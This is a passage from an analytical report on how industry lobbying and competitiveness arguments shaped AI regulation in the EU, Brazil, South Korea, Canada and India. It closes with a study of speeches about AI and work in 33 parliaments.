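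Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, told SOMO that the EU had never used standards to protect fundamental rights before. This may partly explain why the standards were late, since it is easier to specify the strength of a cable than the fairness of a hiring decision. SOMO also says industry often dominates the standards bodies. Companies could in principle have gained time by working slowly on the standards, but SOMO offers no evidence that any did.

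Late standards are a good reason for some delay, but they don't explain the weaker duty on staff training or the exemption for machinery. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties only after a decision confirming that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which apply whether or not the standards are ready. The standards bodies would have had to publish the standards by 2 December 2026 to give companies a full year with them before the December 2027 date.

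Companies had also pressed for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with papers from companies and trade groups. The comparison stops in January, so the last column of the table below adds what legislators adopted, according to Cooley.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
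|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least a year after standards appear (DIGITALEUROPE; CCIA asked for something similar) | Delay until standards and other support are available, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028 | Fixed delays of 16 and 12 months |
| Pause the Act's implementation and enforcement (Meta) | Delay part of it | Delay part of it |
| Stop registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk (DIGITALEUROPE, Dot Europe) | Granted | Refused, but registration is simpler |
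| Allow sensitive personal data to be used against bias in all AI systems (Google and the trade group ITI) | Granted | Granted only where strictly necessary |

The similarities are stronger evidence of influence than usual because the companies had sent many of these papers to the Commission while it was preparing the proposal. But a campaign group looking for matches is more likely to find them than to find requests the Commission ignored. Parliament and the Council also reversed some of the lobbyists' apparent gains by making the rules on registration and sensitive data stricter than the Commission had proposed. Meta failed to stop the duties on general-purpose models, which affect it directly.

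The case that Washington forced the delay is weaker. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) describes President Trump's threat of tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's order for diplomats to undermine the Digital Services Act. These threats must have made European officials more cautious about digital rules in general. Yet the most specific American complaints were about other laws, and Draghi had criticised the AI Act before Trump was re-elected.

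European politics probably shaped the Omnibus more than either American companies or the American government did. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the EU diplomatic service's website, lists the AI changes among ten packages meant to simplify EU law. The others cover subjects such as agriculture, chemicals and cars, which American AI companies had little reason to care about. The machinery exemption helps manufacturers far more than it helps OpenAI. One of Parliament's negotiators defended the deal as a way to "support startups and scaleups", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Even Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think insurers, not technology companies, were mainly responsible for one proposed change to the GDPR.

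The explanations are hard to separate completely. DIGITALEUROPE speaks for European manufacturers, but its members also include the largest American technology companies. It asked for a delay on the grounds that the standards were missing, which was true and made the request more persuasive.

### What counts of meetings can show

Critics often point to technology companies' meetings with EU officials. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is more than one meeting per working day with the Commission and nearly two with Parliament. According to SOMO, AI was the most common subject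 of the Commission meetings.

These counts are good evidence of access. Civil society groups had much less, including in the Commission's formal discussions on simplifying its rules, where 71.1% of participants came from business and 11.3% from civil society, according to The Good Lobby. An official who hears about compliance costs every day and about unfair hiring software once a month may come to see costs as the bigger problem.

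But counting meetings doesn't distinguish a request to repeal the Act from a question about how to comply with it. The 86% also includes both Mistral and Google, so it can't show whether pressure came from Europe or America. And 2023, the year of that lopsided count, ended with a deal that included binding rules for general-purpose models. Showing that meetings changed the law would require comparing what officials wanted before and after them, or finding that companies got more of what they wanted on the subjects they discussed most.

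### Europe as a warning to Americans

While American companies were lobbying in Brussels, Europe was becoming a standard warning in American debates. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 cited Meta's decision to withhold models from the EU. Draghi's report then gave American critics of regulation a European authority to quote. Within weeks, ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) argued that the best option was to "rescind the AI Act and start over". Draghi had asked for simpler rules, and even a year later he wanted to pause only one part of the Act. Because ITIF names Draghi as its source, this is solid evidence that the argument spread from Europe to the United States, but ITIF's recommendation was much more drastic than his.

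ITIF's examples are also weak. It cites the model Meta withheld, but Meta's complaint was about privacy law. It also says the EU lost a multimillion-euro investment when the American start-up Scale AI avoided the EU by choosing London as its headquarters. Regulation may have influenced that choice, but none of the Act's duties yet applied in September 2024, and London has other attractions for an AI company.

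Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, repeated Draghi's figures of 100 laws and 270 regulators and concluded that the EU's approach harms its own companies more than it helps them. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting "European-style" regulation, which it called risk-averse and "speech-limiting". Risk-averse is a reasonable description of the AI Act, and Draghi's report calls many EU laws precautionary. "Speech-limiting" fits Vance's complaint about the Digital Services Act much better than it fits the AI Act, which covers matters such as the testing of medical software.

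Americans who cite Europe as a warning tend to lump its digital laws together. Researchers have measured the GDPR's effects over several years, and some are bad. The AI Act's high-risk duties still don't apply, so there are no such measurements for them, though companies may already have dropped products in anticipation. Neither the GDPR nor the high-risk duties are much like California's SB 53. The closest European equivalent is the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. OpenAI asked California to accept those duties as a substitute for the state's own rules. The AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effects.

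## How far have the arguments travelled to Brazil, South Korea, Canada and India?

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on it. The bill, number 2338/2023, sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies that make or use high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or student admissions, would have to assess them for bias and let people appeal to a human reviewer. Companies would also have to pay copyright holders for material used to train AI.

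The think tank ITS Rio counted 56 obligations in a November 2024 draft of Brazil's AI law, according to *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025). More than half applied equally to developers, distributors and companies that use AI, whereas most of the EU's obligations apply only to developers. Brazilian businesses therefore had their own reasons to object.

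### A quieter campaign

American technology companies had openly fought an earlier Brazilian bill on online platforms, known as the "Fake News" bill. Google warned in a banner on its Brazilian home page that the bill would confuse people about what was true. Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement warning that the bill would hurt small businesses. The federal police investigated Google for possible abuse of economic power, but officials later dropped the case. Congress shelved the bill in 2024.

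Martins thinks the companies changed tactics because of the damage to their reputations. They did not campaign publicly against the AI bill. Sympathetic senators made similar arguments instead, as did experts connected to organisations that the companies funded.

The industry made its case through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). A week before the Senate vote, industry groups told senators in a joint statement, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), that the copyright rules would affect Brazil's competitiveness. The software association ABES warned of lost investment in start-ups and data centres, as BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* reported.

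The companies also had plenty of private access. SOMO's *Brazil* cites a count of 1,850 lobbying meetings on all subjects between 2019 and 2025. SOMO describes this as one every two working days, but those seven years had about 1,750 working days, so the rate was about one a day.

### The trip to Washington

In March 2024 Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who was vice-president of the Senate's AI committee, travelled to Washington with other Brazilian politicians. Movimento Brasil Competitivo, a business-backed group, had planned the visit for a congressional caucus on competitiveness. Its briefing, *Missão Parlamentar para Washington, DC* (2024), gave the aim as a better understanding of the American approach and "international alignment". The draft programme included government agencies, think tanks and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies.

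The delegation included staff from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as the caucus confirmed in its reply to journalists (Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo, *Respostas à reportagem sobre comitiva de IA da Frente Parlamentar*, 2024). The caucus said that Brazil's debate had concentrated too much on the European model, and that the meetings at the White House and in Congress focused on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order ten months after the meetings.

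Martins reports that two senators who made the trip then submitted dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical language. Martins also worked on the fullest investigation of the episode, *The Global Struggle Over How to Regulate AI* (McQue, Martins and colleagues, 2025), for the news site Rest of World. FAUN.dev's summary, which has the same title, attributes 12 amendments to Pontes and 20 to Senator Laércio Oliveira. The Senado Federal's committee record for 5 December 2024 treats six amendments as a group, two each from Pontes, Oliveira and a third senator, Marcos Rogério.

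Two people rarely write the same legal text independently, so the senators probably shared a drafter or one copied the other. The matching text doesn't show who wrote it. Sources in the Senate told the Pulitzer Center's reporters it was "common knowledge" that technology companies wrote amendments, but the Senate refused to release the visitor lists for the committee's final meetings.

ITI links the debates in Brasília and Brussels more directly. One of its vice-presidents was a guest at a Brazilian Senate hearing on 4 September 2024, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The group also lobbied the European Commission over the AI Act.

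### What the Senate changed

American companies gained most from an amendment by Marcos Rogério that took the algorithms that recommend and distribute online content off the high-risk list. This spared Meta, Google, TikTok and X from stricter duties on some of their main products. Senators also removed most references to "information integrity" after companies and opposition politicians said the phrase could justify censorship. The censorship objection came from the fight over the platform bill and had little to do with innovation or foreign competition.

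The economic arguments were less successful. The National Confederation of Industry wanted the law to regulate only the uses of AI listed in its text, while the government wanted regulators to be able to add new ones. The senator in charge of the text rejected the confederation's proposals, along with others from the industry ministry. Industry groups had warned that the copyright rules could make AI development in Brazil "unfeasible", but the Senate kept the duty to pay copyright holders.

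### Lobbying in the Chamber

The dispute moved to the Chamber in 2025. The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos obtained the Chamber's access records and found at least 83 visits by lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between 20 May and October. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* also compares what lobbyists and deputies said. In June an OpenAI executive, Nicolas Robinson Andrade, said investment would "flow toward countries with favorable regulatory environments". On 2 September, the same day he met Andrade, the deputy Vitor Lippi told the AI committee that "these things migrate from one place to another, just like investments".

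Lippi's office replied that the meeting took place at 5.30 p.m., after the hearing, and that he had held this view for years. If so, the meeting can't explain the speech. He may have heard Andrade's earlier remark, but long before OpenAI existed, politicians were warning that investors would go elsewhere.

Later that month several deputies, including the one drafting the Chamber's version of the bill, visited Silicon Valley. Itamaraty's *Comissão especial sobre IA. Visita ao vale do silício. Relato de reuniões* (2025), a report by the Brazilian consulate in San Francisco, describes the meetings. Apple had no objection to the AI bill but warned the deputies against copying Europe in a separate bill on digital markets, citing AirPods' live translation feature, which then had no European launch date. Anthropic suggested that Brazil concentrate on gaps in existing law, and supported compulsory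 testing of frontier models before sale.

The consul-general, Ronaldo Costa Filho, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models and blocked dangerous uses. He concluded that requiring this by law in Brazil wouldn't keep these companies out or harm start-ups that build on compliant models. His reasoning is sound for those duties, but it doesn't extend to copyright payments, which the companies weren't already making.

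The bill then stalled. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported in June that the Chamber's president had postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. In July the vote was put off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). President Lula has sent Congress a separate bill to set up a national AI oversight system, but it leaves the most sensitive restrictions to the stalled bill (The Brazilian Report, *Lula presents Congress with AI bill*). The delay suits the stalled bill's opponents, but the election and the need for a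 deal between the two houses would explain much of it without any lobbying.

### How the arguments changed in Brazil

Brazilian politicians talk about falling behind or depending on foreigners, since Brazil has no lead over China to protect. Lippi's office said the country had to choose between being "merely a user and spectator" of AI and becoming a developer. But *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (Global Voices, 2024) found supporters of regulation using the same fear, arguing that Brazil had to regulate AI to avoid falling behind. Others wanted Brazil to lead the world in technology law again, as they felt it had with its 2014 law on internet rights.

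Fear of dependence can also support policies unrelated to light regulation. Nvidia told the visiting deputies that a country loses out if it gives away its data and then pays heavily for AI trained on it, and advised keeping public data in local storage. That advice suits a company that sells chips for data centres, and it contrasts with Nvidia's argument in Washington for sharing American technology abroad.

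The innovation flight argument changes in Brazil because few leading AI developers are based there. Opponents of SB 1047 said California would lose companies it already had, while Brazilian critics warn about investment that has yet to arrive. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports the industry's claim that copyright payments could push model training abroad. This would undermine R$23 billion ($4.1 billion) of government AI investment and a programme of tax breaks for data centres.

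This version is harder to test, since nobody can count the data centres that companies decided not to build. It also combines two activities, training models and running them. A data centre in Brazil can run models trained elsewhere, so a charge for training data gives its owner no obvious reason to leave. The argument is stronger for Brazilian developers, who would pay for material that foreign rivals might use free. The size of that disadvantage depends on whether the final law also covers models trained abroad and sold in Brazil. Creators reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying them.

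Pontes found a new use for the familiar point that large companies can easily handle compliance. He told Congresso em Foco that these companies already had compliance systems, so the public was in no danger and Congress had no need to hurry. He was treating voluntary practices as a substitute for a law, which works only if the companies keep following them.

Much of this has domestic roots. Brazilian businesses have complained for decades about the "Custo Brasil", the cost that taxes, bureaucracy and poor infrastructure add to operating in the country. Movimento Brasil Competitivo puts it at R$1.7 trillion a year. A group with that complaint would probably have opposed a law with 56 obligations even if nobody had gone to Washington. Brazilian business was also divided, since the banking federation Febraban backed the Senate's final text as "adequate and viable".

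The American government also uses trade pressure, which is blunter than persuasion, to influence other countries' digital rules. Agência Pública (2026) counted at least ten countries whose trade agreements or commitments with the United States included demands about digital services. Many of these agreements and commitments were made in response to Trump's tariffs. A government that drops a rule to avoid a tariff may still think the rule was a good one.

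### South Korea, Canada and India

| Country | Position on AI law | Prominent argument | Who made it | Foreign example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | General law in force since January 2026 | Domestic start-ups will bear costs that foreign rivals escape | Start-ups and their associations | The EU's delay of its own rules |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Canada will lose out if it regulates alone | Technology executives, later the AI minister | The United States and China |
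| India | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines | Rules would hold back start-ups and the spread of AI | Founders, investors and officials | The US moratorium, wrongly described as law |

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as lending and health care, and adds safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In a December 2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% of AI start-ups said they weren't ready for it. That figure doesn't measure the cost of complying. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

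Korean companies also fear "reverse discrimination", in which officials enforce the law against firms in Seoul while smaller foreign competitors ignore it. They made the same complaint in earlier disputes over internet platforms, so the argument need not have come from the United States. The remedy might be to enforce the law more strictly against foreign firms rather than to weaken it.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament as he prepared to resign, so its end does not show that its opponents had won the argument. Some civil society groups had also opposed it as too weak. According to a passage from a Rest of World investigation, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *The Global Struggle Over How to Regulate A.I*, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI resisted comprehensive AI rules in Canada as well as in California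 and the EU. The passage doesn't say which arguments they used in Ottawa.

The best-known Canadian argument against AI regulation came from Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify. In 2023 he objected even to a voluntary code, saying that Canada needed builders more than referees and should let other countries regulate. In his version of the innovation flight argument, companies would leave those countries for Canada. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in 2025, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. Canadians have worried for decades about losing scientists and companies to the United States, so such arguments are persuasive there even without lobbying.

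In March 2024 the Indian government advised platforms to get permission before releasing inadequately tested AI models. Indian founders protested, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the advisory a travesty. Within two weeks the government dropped the permission requirement. Aakrit Vaish, an adviser to the government's AI programme, was therefore exaggerating when he later told Rest of World that regulation was "actually not even a conversation".

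Casado's remark directly connects the Indian dispute to the firm that fought SB 1047 a few months later. But local founders had also protested, and ministers had more reason to listen to them. In its November 2025 guidelines, the government concluded that existing laws could deal with most risks for now. India also has its own motives for light rules, including its large software industry and its hopes of using cheap AI to improve farming and health care and to serve speakers of its many languages.

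Foreign examples can get distorted as they spread. One Indian policy brief said that a proposed US moratorium on state AI laws had been enacted, but the Senate had voted it down, as The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium* reported. The mistake matters because a failed proposal is a much weaker precedent for light regulation than a law.

### Competitiveness in 33 parliaments

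*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Brazil, Canada and India are included, but South Korea is not. The study covers only what politicians say about AI and work, so it leaves out most debate about catastrophic risks, open-weight models and other parts of AI policy.

They first searched for words related to AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that concerned work and classified each by whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and by what the speaker proposed to do. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model's classifications matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time on relevance. The model was somewhat less accurate at classifying the arguments.

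Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8% of the talk about opportunities, compared with 34.9% for productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages. Falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8% of the talk about threats, compared with 53.1% for lost jobs and incomes. These shares are less reliable than the main classifications because Chueri and Törnberg used software to group short summaries of the speeches by similarity, then labelled the groups themselves. They treat the results as an aid to interpretation.

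Of the responses that politicians proposed, 55.2% supported adoption and investment, and 21.8% supported regulation or restriction. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36.1%, so Brazil's dispute over training data is less unusual than it looks.

The study also suggests why similar arguments can appear in different countries without spreading between them. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. Every government has to answer for growth and jobs, so ministers in Ottawa and Delhi may arrive at arguments about competitiveness independently.

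The study covers only full sittings of lower houses. For Brazil, this excludes most of the places where lobbying was easiest to see, including the Senate, which passed the AI bill, and the Chamber committee where Lippi spoke about investment.
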